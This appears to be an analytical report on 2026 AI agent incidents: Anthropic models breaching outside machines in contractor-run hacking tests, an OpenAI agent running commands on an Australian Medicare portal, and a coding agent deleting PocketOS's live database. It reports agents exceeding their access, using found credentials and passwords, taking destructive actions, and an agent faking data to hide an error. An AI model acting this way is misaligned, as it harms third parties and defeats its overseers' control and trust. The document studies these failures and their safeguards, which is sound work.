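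The model accidentally gave its practice target an address that clashed with another machine's, so it could no longer reach the target. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it found a third party's machine, took administrator control with a password stored there, and read one person's personal information. It raised the possibility that the systems were unrelated to the exercise in only about 1 per cent of its reasoning passages.

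Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, largely because the model tried to stop. But the incident arguably reflects worse on the company. The open connection was in Irregular's environment, but the broken exit was Anthropic's. No one read the record of the attack for about seven months, and reading it in January might have revealed the open connection before the other three incidents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler had already commented on the July disclosure that "Logs no one queries are archaeology." Anthropic has since screened about 481 million transcripts and reports no other case as severe.

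### Meta, Google and Irregular's reply

Irregular tested other developers' models too. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website that shared a name with the fictional target in an Irregular exercise. The same week, Meta confirmed that one of its models had breached an outside company during an Irregular test. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Meta, like OpenAI, blamed a misconfigured testing environment. StartupCafe reports that Meta learned of the incident from Irregular.

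*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed the breaches only in September. Irregular then said that all four developers' breaches came from the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. If so, Google had known for about seven weeks before confirming the breaches. Irregular seems to have learned of the problem from a customer, since Anthropic notified it on 27 July, two days before it notified OpenAI.

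Irregular has only partly answered the criticism. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that in early August the company refused to say whether the fault had affected any other clients. Irregular later said that it had already told Google by then. In its post of 14 August, it accepted that it had unintentionally left internet access on. It blamed the clash of names on "human oversight", saying that its engineers had invented a company and their background check had missed a little-known site with the same name. It also said that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's confirmation came five weeks after the post.

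Irregular says the disclosures are "not materially separate incidents" because they arose from a single evaluation scenario, but in Anthropic's account each of the three July incidents had a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He is right, because one open connection led to intrusions at several organisations, and each needed to know what had happened to its own systems. Woodward also complained that Irregular had explained the clash of names in three incompatible ways. That complaint seems less fair. A check can miss a site because few people know about it, and Irregular's advice to recheck names before every run is sensible whatever the cause.

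### "As if the responsibility were ours alone"

In its July report, Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed, but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this to blameless postmortems, reviews that look for causes in systems and procedures rather than fault individuals.

The sentence concerns the fixes. Anthropic accepts a duty to repair problems and prevent new ones, including in the parts of the testing process that its contractors run. It can act before the two companies agree on who did what. But "as if" implies that the responsibility is not Anthropic's alone. The company does not admit carelessness or offer compensation, although it says it is helping the affected organisations to put things right.

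The same Anthropic report also names the contractor, Irregular, and attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". That wording involves both parties, whereas OpenAI and Meta described a misconfiguration in an environment that Irregular ran. Press coverage did not always preserve this distinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote of a misconfiguration by Irregular.

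How a company describes an error can affect what it does next. If it attributes the error to a contractor, the obvious remedy is for the contractor to correct it, but a developer that treats the error as its own also has to ask why it never checked. Anthropic did ask, and a month later it conceded more than it had in July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its earlier security drive had missed outside evaluations "above all". A company can still examine its own practices after naming a contractor, as OpenAI did when it promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, their isolation and their monitoring.

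Anthropic's formula also has a drawback, because a review that faults nobody can leave out who misunderstood what. In July Anthropic wrote that neither company had known about the open connection, but it did not explain what each had misunderstood about the set-up. The organisations that Claude broke into have good reason to want that explanation.

### Who could have prevented the error

Three roles matter here: the developer, the evaluator that ran the environment, and the author of each scenario. Irregular filled the last two. For Anthropic's four incidents, control was divided roughly like this:

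| What went wrong | Who controlled it | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Test machines had a live internet connection | Irregular | Trying to reach an outside address from every machine |
| The prompt said there was no connection and set no limits on where to look | Anthropic | Testing the claim; listing what was off limits |
| A made-up company shared its name with a real one | Irregular, as scenario author | Looking the name up again before each run |
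| Runs went on after the practice target had become unreachable | Both | Ending a run when its target stops responding |
| The command for giving up failed | Anthropic | Trying the command beforehand |
| Nobody was watching | Both | An alarm for any outside connection |
| Models carried on despite signs that the target was real | Anthropic | Release tests with no permitted solution |

The first row matters most because Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and Irregular was best placed to isolate them. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. Irregular says it usually has to complete evaluations in 48 to 72 hours. If its customers set those deadlines, they share responsibility for any checks it skipped to meet them.

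The two companies describe the prompt differently. Irregular stresses that the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target, while Anthropic says that they set no limits on the search. Both can be true, since giving a model an address does not forbid it from looking elsewhere. Anthropic thought in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but its later experiments cast some doubt on this. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 actions might have lost its effect long before it was needed.

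Monitoring would have been a better safeguard, because there was plenty of time to intervene. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 reached the real internet at its 30th action but did not publish its package until about the 1,400th. In a test that is supposed to be offline, any successful connection to the outside is a sign that something is wrong, even though, as Irregular points out, hacking tests produce so much suspicious activity that a real attack is hard to spot.

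Constantin concludes that a single misconfigured environment shows a problem with supplier management, whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would have shown something about what the models can do. Anthropic's September findings suggest that both were involved. Managing a supplier is the customer's job. Anthropic decided to run its models without their usual safeguards in Irregular's environment, so it had to make sure that the environment was closed. Irregular is still responsible for leaving the connection open, but its mistake does not reduce Anthropic's duty to check.

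The organisations that the models broke into had much less control. Irregular says that the real site attacked because of its name lacked several common security practices, and that most advanced models could easily have exploited it. The weak security helps to explain why the attacks succeeded, but the site's owner had never agreed to take part in a test.

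## An OpenAI agent and the Australian Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government server in June was looking up how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). By contrast, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and Irregular's exercises were also hacking tests.

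### How a lookup became a break-in

OpenAI sets its models many research questions of this kind to teach them to find and interpret public information, and it expected the agent to use published figures. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to an Information Age timeline based on government emails and texts. Services Australia, which runs the national health insurance scheme, Medicare, uses this site to give researchers aggregated figures. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent began with routine requests there, some of which the site refused. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

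The site has a public reporting interface that returns figures on request. The agent found that it could also use the interface to make the server carry out other instructions, without an account or password. It ran commands, read source code, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. According to OpenAI, the agent was looking for the spending figure throughout.

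OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal does not hold any. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* overstates the case by referring to an AI that "hacked national medical databases". The damage was small partly because the agent was only looking for a statistic, whereas an intruder who can run commands on a server can usually do much more than read files.

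### Why the ordinary task matters

Two of the explanations for the July breach do not apply to the Medicare case. The agent was searching for figures on skin medicines, so nobody could have mistaken an attack on a server for part of the task. OpenAI also had no reason to switch off refusals, because it was not measuring the model's hacking ability.

The experimental model lacked some of the usual safeguards. Someone may have removed them, or the model may still have been in training and not yet received them. Either way, OpenAI was running it on the live internet, where it could reach other people's servers.

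OpenAI has a better argument for that access than it had in July, since an agent cannot learn to research public statistics without public websites. But the access can be limited. An agent can work from saved copies of pages or through a tool that only fetches them, and a monitor can stop a run that keeps probing a site after a refusal. Some of these restrictions would have ruled out legitimate tasks, because many statistics sites produce a table only in reply to a query. OpenAI has since added network restrictions, wider monitoring and controls to block live internet access. Adding these measures afterwards does not prove that OpenAI was careless to operate without them, but it does suggest that the company finds the burden acceptable.

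OpenAI had less warning in June than it had by 7 July, when it restarted its hacking tests. The spreadsheet agent's attack of 8 May is a close precedent, but OpenAI may have learned of it only later. METR's findings on constraint violations were already public, so this general kind of act was foreseeable, though there is no good evidence that anyone at OpenAI expected it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later called the breach "not super-sophisticated". A simple break-in is easier to foresee, though Kwon may have meant the remark as reassurance.

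### Who knew, and when

The breach happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Most reports give the American date. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of OpenAI's email, 10 September. The gap is 83 days when both dates are given in the same time zone.

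Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed anything in June. OpenAI found the breach during the review that it began after the Hugging Face incident, which covered billions of runs, and its security team had written it up by 12 August. (TechRadar dates the discovery to July in one passage and to mid-August in another. OpenAI says mid-August.)

At 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon, during their daily check of the inbox. After the weekend, on 15 September, the agency confirmed the flaw and reported the matter to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian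 time.

OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia after writing up the breach, and the government took another 14 days to tell the public. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better, since staff checked it once a day and it attracted hoaxes. In the emails, government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, so the government, too, wanted to have its facts in order before speaking. A short delay in telling the public can be justified because the owner can repair the server in the meantime, but the owner can't repair a flaw that nobody has reported to it.

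### The month after OpenAI knew

Surprise may reduce OpenAI's blame for what the agent did in June. It does not reduce the company's blame for how it responded after 12 August, because by then it knew what had happened and its staff were deciding how to respond. They would have had the same duty to warn Services Australia even if the breach had been entirely unforeseeable.

The duty was unusually strong because Services Australia depended on OpenAI for the information. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The flaw could be exploited without a password, so each day of delay left the server open to anyone else who found the flaw.

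ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", and Kwon gave the hearing much the same reason. This explanation deserves some weight, because a search through billions of runs turns up many things that only look like break-ins, and a company that reports every suspicion wastes the time of the people it warns.

But the extra month did not produce an accurate account. In the email, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, whereas its statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that believes its passwords and keys are safe has less reason to replace them. A two-line warning in August might also have contained mistakes, but Services Australia could have started work on the flaw.

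Kwon also cited the novelty of the situation, which is harder to accept. OpenAI took only a day to disclose its part in the Hugging Face breach, although silence would have been difficult once Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Anthropic is perhaps a fairer comparison, since it began notifying the organisations affected by Claude's break-ins about three days after discovering them. Anthropic had far fewer runs to check, but that better explains why OpenAI was slow to discover the intrusion than why it was slow to give warning. OpenAI has since shown that it can move faster. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* says that in the week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

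The choice of inbox added to the delay. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk*, the agency's public page for tip-offs, tells people to report cyber-attacks to the Australian Signals Directorate instead. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI used the inbox behind that page, but its message resembled a tip-off. OpenAI wrote that it was notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability", recommended that the responsible team investigate, offered a briefing and signed off with "Best".

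Companies often write to one another in this way about software flaws. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports weaknesses it finds in other people's products, and its security team may have used a familiar format. A researcher who notices a weakness and reports it is helping the owner, but OpenAI's model had already used the weakness to get in and had taken data. Although the email described the access, a reader who took its opening at face value would have put it in the queue for vulnerabilities, which is roughly what happened.

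OpenAI was already under pressure over its disclosure practices that week because of another case. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for a decade. The next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks, and it emailed Services Australia within the week. It is unknown whether the wiki report prompted the email.

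OpenAI published its reporting framework on 16 September with six cases, but left out the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware points out that the framework puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. The omission seems defensible, since Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before and a public notice could have drawn attackers to it. OpenAI's mistake was leaving the agency itself uninformed for so long.

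### OpenAI's wording, from the email to the hearing

OpenAI described the breach four times in under a month. Information Age reproduces the main part of the email. OpenAI's public apology is *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* quotes Kwon's opening words to the committee.

| Date and audience (2026) | On what the models did | On what OpenAI did |
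|---|---|---|
| 10 September, email to Services Australia | A model "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions" | Its review had found the activity, and it offered a briefing |
| 24 September, statement to the press | "our models took actions we did not intend" | It had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information |
| 28 September, public apology | Models accessed sites "in ways they were not authorised to" | It should have handled its response better, and it was sorry |
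| 6 October, parliamentary hearing | Models accessed sites "in ways they were not directed to" | Its response "was not good enough", and it should have told those affected much sooner |

The statements about the models change little after the email. "Not intended", "not authorised" and "not directed" all compare the models' behaviour with what OpenAI wanted. All three are probably true, but they don't address whether OpenAI should have expected the behaviour, or its decision to let an experimental model use live websites. OpenAI mentions the missing safeguards in its apology, as part of the background.

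"Authorised" also leaves unclear whose permission counts. OpenAI's apology refers to actions "that we had not authorised it to take", but only Services Australia could have authorised anyone to run commands on its server. "Directed" is weaker still, because an agent takes most of its steps, including the harmless ones, without direction. The change to "directed" is noticeable because Kwon's opening statement otherwise follows the written apology almost word for word. The government was then examining whether the breach had broken the law, and authorisation is a loaded word in that setting. A lawyer may have suggested the change, or it may mean nothing.

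OpenAI's description of what the agent had reached varied more. In the email, the company listed parts of program files and settings, a list of files, and a small test file that the model had created on the server. Two weeks later it told the press that the information "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names". The word "included" makes that statement accurate, but it was milder than the description Services Australia already had. The commands, the credentials and the source code appeared in the apology four days later.

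OpenAI's account of its own conduct changed the most, from an offer of help to an admission of fault. By the time of that admission, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded to Albanese that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here". OpenAI also said that the breach should not have happened, but its clearest admissions concern the delay, for which it could not claim surprise as an excuse.

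### The other sites and organisations

Albanese had named three other Australian bodies whose websites OpenAI's models might have touched, and Marles said on 24 September that those contacts appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. That was too reassuring, at least judging by what OpenAI wrote four days later:

- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime-mapping tool that supplies browsers with credentials for its requests. The system returned configuration data, logs and details of operational jobs.
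- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve configuration data and aggregate survey statistics from a reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the agency meant to be accessible.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents collected statistics that appear to have been public. Their attempts to get around access controls failed.

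TechRadar reports that OpenAI later added a fifth site, a fire-history service run by the New South Wales parks agency. A model researching wildfires sent the service specially written queries to work out details of its database that the agency had not meant to expose.

These cases vary considerably in seriousness. Using a key left in the open is less serious than making a server run commands, and OpenAI reports no access to individual medical or criminal records in any of them. But the agents were working on subjects as different as spending, crime, health and wildfires, and in several cases they went beyond the published figures when they found another way to get data. That makes it harder to dismiss the Medicare breach as a one-off, even though these are a handful of cases from a review of billions of runs.

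OpenAI told the committee that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. Not all of these incidents were break-ins, since the Australian list includes a site that was not compromised. The total may well rise as OpenAI's review continues. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI says it is using around 7,000 processors to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

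### The Australian inquiries

The government set up a taskforce under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to review how it handles AI-related cyber incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate is helping with a separate forensic investigation. Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, Cyprus Mail reports. The portal was old, and Gallagher has asked for its data to be moved to the government's better-protected open data site.

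Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, because criminals could use agents to do deliberately what OpenAI's agent had done by accident. The advice is sound, though somewhat awkward coming from the company whose model broke in. An outdated server made the breach easier, and the agency should have noticed it, but neither was a reason for OpenAI to wait before telling the agency.

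The hearing on 6 October was part of a wider parliamentary inquiry into AI. Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the breach "utterly unacceptable", though this was her own view and not a committee finding. Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon. By then Albanese had softened his tone. Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public* reports that he welcomed the apology and described OpenAI as very constructive and open.

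Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information. He also said the company had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions and should have consulted more people. Under a voluntary standard, the company whose agent did the damage decides when the facts are certain enough to share, and it usually has something to lose by sharing them. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting.

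Gallagher released almost 100 pages of emails and texts on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age wrote that by 1 December the breach had strengthened the government's case for introducing dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

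## Commercial agents that harm customers: the PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking software to car rental firms. PocketOS was a paying customer that had deployed the agent itself, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own agents when those agents broke into other organisations' systems. PocketOS shared control over what happened with the maker of the model, the maker of the coding tool and a cloud host.

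### The deletion and the recovery

The agent was part of Cursor, a program for writing software, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it encountered a mismatch between credentials. Though nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway.

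To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give Railway instructions, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also be used to delete volumes, including the one that held the live database. The agent sent a single command, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. This deleted both the database and the backups that PocketOS relied on, in nine seconds by Crane's account.

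The next day, a Saturday, firms had no record of the renters who arrived to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data on the Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes from the time he connected with Crane. Crane says he alerted Cooper and another Railway executive on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and that more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. The company had the data all along. Abdelwahab, in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*,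 explains that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. If someone at Railway had known this on Friday afternoon, the rental firms could probably have avoided most of Saturday's disruption.

Much of the coverage concentrated on what Crane called the agent's confession. He asked the agent why it had deleted the data, and it replied that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this reply as testimony. Parts of it can be checked, such as the text of the rules and the fact that nobody requested a deletion. The claim about guessing can't be checked, because a model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation that may not match whatever produced the command. In September,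 Anthropic conceded much the same about its own incidents.

### What each company could have foreseen and prevented

By April 2026 the industry had a well-publicised precedent. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). The OECD's machine-written summary, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), says that the user, Jason Lemkin, had explicitly told the agent not to alter the code, that the agent made up data to hide the error, and that the loss was permanent. But Ticong's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the data had been restored and called the incident "unacceptable".

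Replit's agent disobeyed a direct order, whereas PocketOS's agent broke standing rules and, if its explanation is right, did not realise that the volume was live. In both cases, the customer relied on written instructions to protect the data. After the Replit incident, it was foreseeable that an agent might ignore such instructions and delete something important.

Railway had already foreseen accidental deletion. Someone who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts relied on getting immediate results from the programming interface. That is a fair reason to leave out a confirmation box, which a script can't answer, but hardly a reason to leave out the 48-hour delay, which lets the script carry on. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself.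 His suggestions include typing the volume's name, which an agent could easily do, and approval by text message, which would be harder for it. Railway extended the delay to programs within four days of the PocketOS deletion, so the change was apparently small, although Cooper says that improvements were already in development.

Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access and that every token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens did exist, restricted to a single project and environment, and that this one had the widest access available. He also admits that the screen for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. As he describes them, even the narrower tokens restrict only which project and environment a token works in, not which actions it can perform there. A token for managing the live system's web addresses might therefore still have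 been able to delete the live database. Crane seems to be wrong that Railway offered no limits, but right that it lacked the most useful kind, a limit on what a token can do.

**PocketOS** left the token where the agent could read it. Critics, including The Daily WTF in *Empty Pockets*, reasonably fault the company for this, because keeping keys out of ordinary project files was sound practice long before AI agents existed. Crane replies that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. His ignorance is a partial excuse, since a customer can reasonably expect a token made for managing web addresses to work only on web addresses. It does less to excuse the lack of a recent backup outside Railway. Such a backup would have limited the damage from a fire, a burglar or a careless employee as well as from an agent, so PocketOS had reason to keep one even if it foresaw nothing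 about AI.

**Cursor** chose when its agent had to stop and ask. Crane quotes its documentation as saying that guardrails can stop commands that might "alter or destroy production environments". He also says that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug after an agent deleted files even though the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Crane was angry and had an interest in the matter, but if his account is roughly accurate, Cursor knew that its agents sometimes ignored limits and still advertised those limits as protection. It could have made the agent ask for approval before sending an irreversible command to an outside service, although people who are interrupted too often start to approve everything without looking.

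**Anthropic** had the least control over the details, since it could not know which volume was live or what the token allowed. But it had trained the model, and its records included a warning that nobody there had yet read, the January transcript in which an early version of Opus 4.6 took over a third party's machine. By September the company had another case to explain, this time involving both its model and its tool. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

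Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly on its part in the PocketOS deletion when Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) appeared after the recovery. Railway was more forthcoming, though Cooper's statement to ABC News blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions. That wording makes the customer look like the main culprit, but PocketOS had left the token in a file rather than granting it to the agent in any ordinary sense. Cooper also admitted in the statement that the old route lacked the delay, and said that Railway had fixed it.

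Of the four, Railway could have prevented the loss most easily, because it controlled both the delete command and the backups. PocketOS comes next, as much for the missing copy as for the token. This ranking concerns only the damage. Cursor and Anthropic are responsible for the agent trying to delete something when it had a login problem.

### Where the usual division of roles breaks down

The usual categories of developer, deployer and user fit this case badly. Anthropic developed the model, and Cursor deployed it in a product. But PocketOS decided where the agent would work and what it could access, so PocketOS was arguably a deployer as well as the user. Railway was none of these, although the deletion happened on its servers.

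*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) assigns roles by function instead of by company. Whoever writes the agent's standing instructions and decides when it asks for confirmation is acting as a developer, whoever supplies its credentials is acting as a deployer, and whoever makes the immediate request is the user. On this view, Cursor was partly a developer. Brinsa says that the PocketOS agent's rules prohibited the deletion but its token allowed it, and that the agent never exceeded the access it had been given. The second claim is too generous to the agent and too hard on PocketOS, because nobody gave the agent that token. It went looking for one, as an employee might search a colleague's desk for the key to the safe. PocketOS should have secured the token, but failing to do so did not amount to giving the agent permission to use it.

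Brinsa also reports that in September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, objected to treating AI tools as independent actors. Ferguson said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had done what it was told. PocketOS is a counterexample if Crane's account is accurate, because its agent had been told not to take this kind of action. Ferguson's broader objection still holds, since even an agent that disobeys its instructions gets its power from the people who connected it to other systems.

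Cloud companies settled a similar question years ago with a rule that the vendor secures the cloud and the customer secures what it puts there. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) argues that agents need a new arrangement, because authority now passes along a chain of models, platforms, clouds and customers, and someone has to decide in advance who can stop an action and who pays for it. Under the old rule, Railway would be responsible for its delete command and PocketOS for its token, but the rule doesn't cover a third company's agent that finds and uses the token.

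### How contracts allocate the loss

Contracts often determine who pays for a loss before anyone has asked who was at fault. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest builders of agents has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Read literally, this would leave the customer with the whole loss even when a fault in the model caused it. The clause's actual effect depends on the surrounding wording, such as whether "mistake" covers actions as well as wrong answers, and on whether a court would enforce it.

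Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for "all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions", where "Actions" are things Claude does based on a user's inputs. Users must also promise that directing Claude to act will not break any applicable law. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes another line from the same document, which warns that actions may not be "error free or operate as you intended". Users therefore accept responsibility for actions that Anthropic warns may not be what they wanted.

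A company that puts this warning in its terms can hardly claim to be surprised by unintended actions in general. But lawyers write such warnings to cover everything, so this one is poor evidence that anyone at Anthropic expected a particular kind of accident.

Those terms are for individuals and would not have governed PocketOS's dealings with Cursor. Anthropic's terms for institutions take a similar approach, at least in places. Its terms for schools, for example, make the customer responsible for "all activity under its account". Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) also warns that under Anthropic's new usage policy, a business that runs a public chatbot on Claude may face consequences for its users' conduct.

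Vendors do accept some risks. From January 2024, Anthropic's commercial terms promised to defend paying customers against claims that their use of Claude infringed someone's copyright, patent or trade secret, as Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes. Several competitors had made similar promises. Anthropic's promise did not cover deleted databases, and even for copyright it excluded claims arising from combining Claude with other companies' technology, as most agents do. Still, the promise shows that developers will take on a risk when business customers are worried enough to demand protection.

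Much of the loss can reasonably be left with the customer, who decides what an agent can reach, knows which of its own systems matter, and can keep backups. A developer that insured every customer against every accident would have to charge careful customers for accidents that careless ones caused. This argument is weaker when the customer can neither inspect nor change the cause of the failure. PocketOS could write rules for the agent, but it could not retrain the model or test Cursor's guardrails against every command. If the contract also spares the vendor the cost of such failures, the vendor has less reason to fix them.

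A contract binds only the parties that agree to it. PocketOS had agreements with its suppliers, and the rental firms had agreements with PocketOS. A person who came to collect a car on Saturday had probably never heard of any of the four companies, and Cursor's terms could not take away any legal claim that person had. The claim might still be weak, because courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence. Similarly, Services Australia had never agreed to bear the risk of an OpenAI agent running commands on its server.

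A contract can determine who reimburses whom afterwards. If an injured outsider sues the developer and wins, a clause may entitle the developer to recover the money from its customer. But if the customer is a small company with no money, the developer will bear the loss despite the clause.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company that tried to distance itself from its own AI concerns Air Canada's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on the airline's website. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days, but its answer linked to a page that said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt applied after his flight, and Air Canada refused.

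He took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, mostly online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The airline may not have meant to go that far. In February 2024 the tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one page was reliable and another was not. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

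The ruling clearly rejects the idea that a company's software is responsible for its own actions. Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result, and notes that an influential American summary of the law of agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. If a rental firm had sued PocketOS over the lost bookings, blaming the agent would probably have failed as a defence too.

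Moffatt v. Air Canada is well known, but small-claims rulings like it do not bind other courts. The case involved a chatbot that gave wrong information to a customer who relied on it, so nobody had to decide whether a company should have foreseen that its agent would use a stranger's password or delete something. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which leaves open what would happen to a company that had taken reasonable care and whose agent still did something unexpected.

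The tribunal also did not have to divide responsibility among several companies, since Moffatt sued only the airline. It did not decide the effect of a clause like "solely responsible" either. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but did not produce the relevant part, and the tribunal gave the point no weight. American law is already clearer about agents that buy things. Dickinson Wright notes that under a statute in force in nearly every state, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind the company using it even if no human reviewed the deal.

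## Hazard analysis: working out what an agent could do before it runs

A company that claims to have taken reasonable care with an agent should be able to show how thoroughly it looked for possible harms before it switched the agent on. Chemical plants, aircraft makers and nuclear operators have done this for decades through hazard analysis, a structured search, before operation, for the ways a system could cause harm. The search produces a list of things that must not happen and a control for each. It also leaves a dated record, which is useful if someone later claims that nobody could have foreseen an accident.

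### Who failed to consider what

Hazard analysis is meant to catch a "failure to consider the full range of options". The phrase has no settled technical meaning, and the failure could be by the developers, the agent or the people who respond when something goes wrong.

Developers fail in this way when they plan for an agent's intended actions but don't list the others its tools allow. OpenAI gave its agents a package server so they could install software, but the agents also used it to leave messages and reach the internet.

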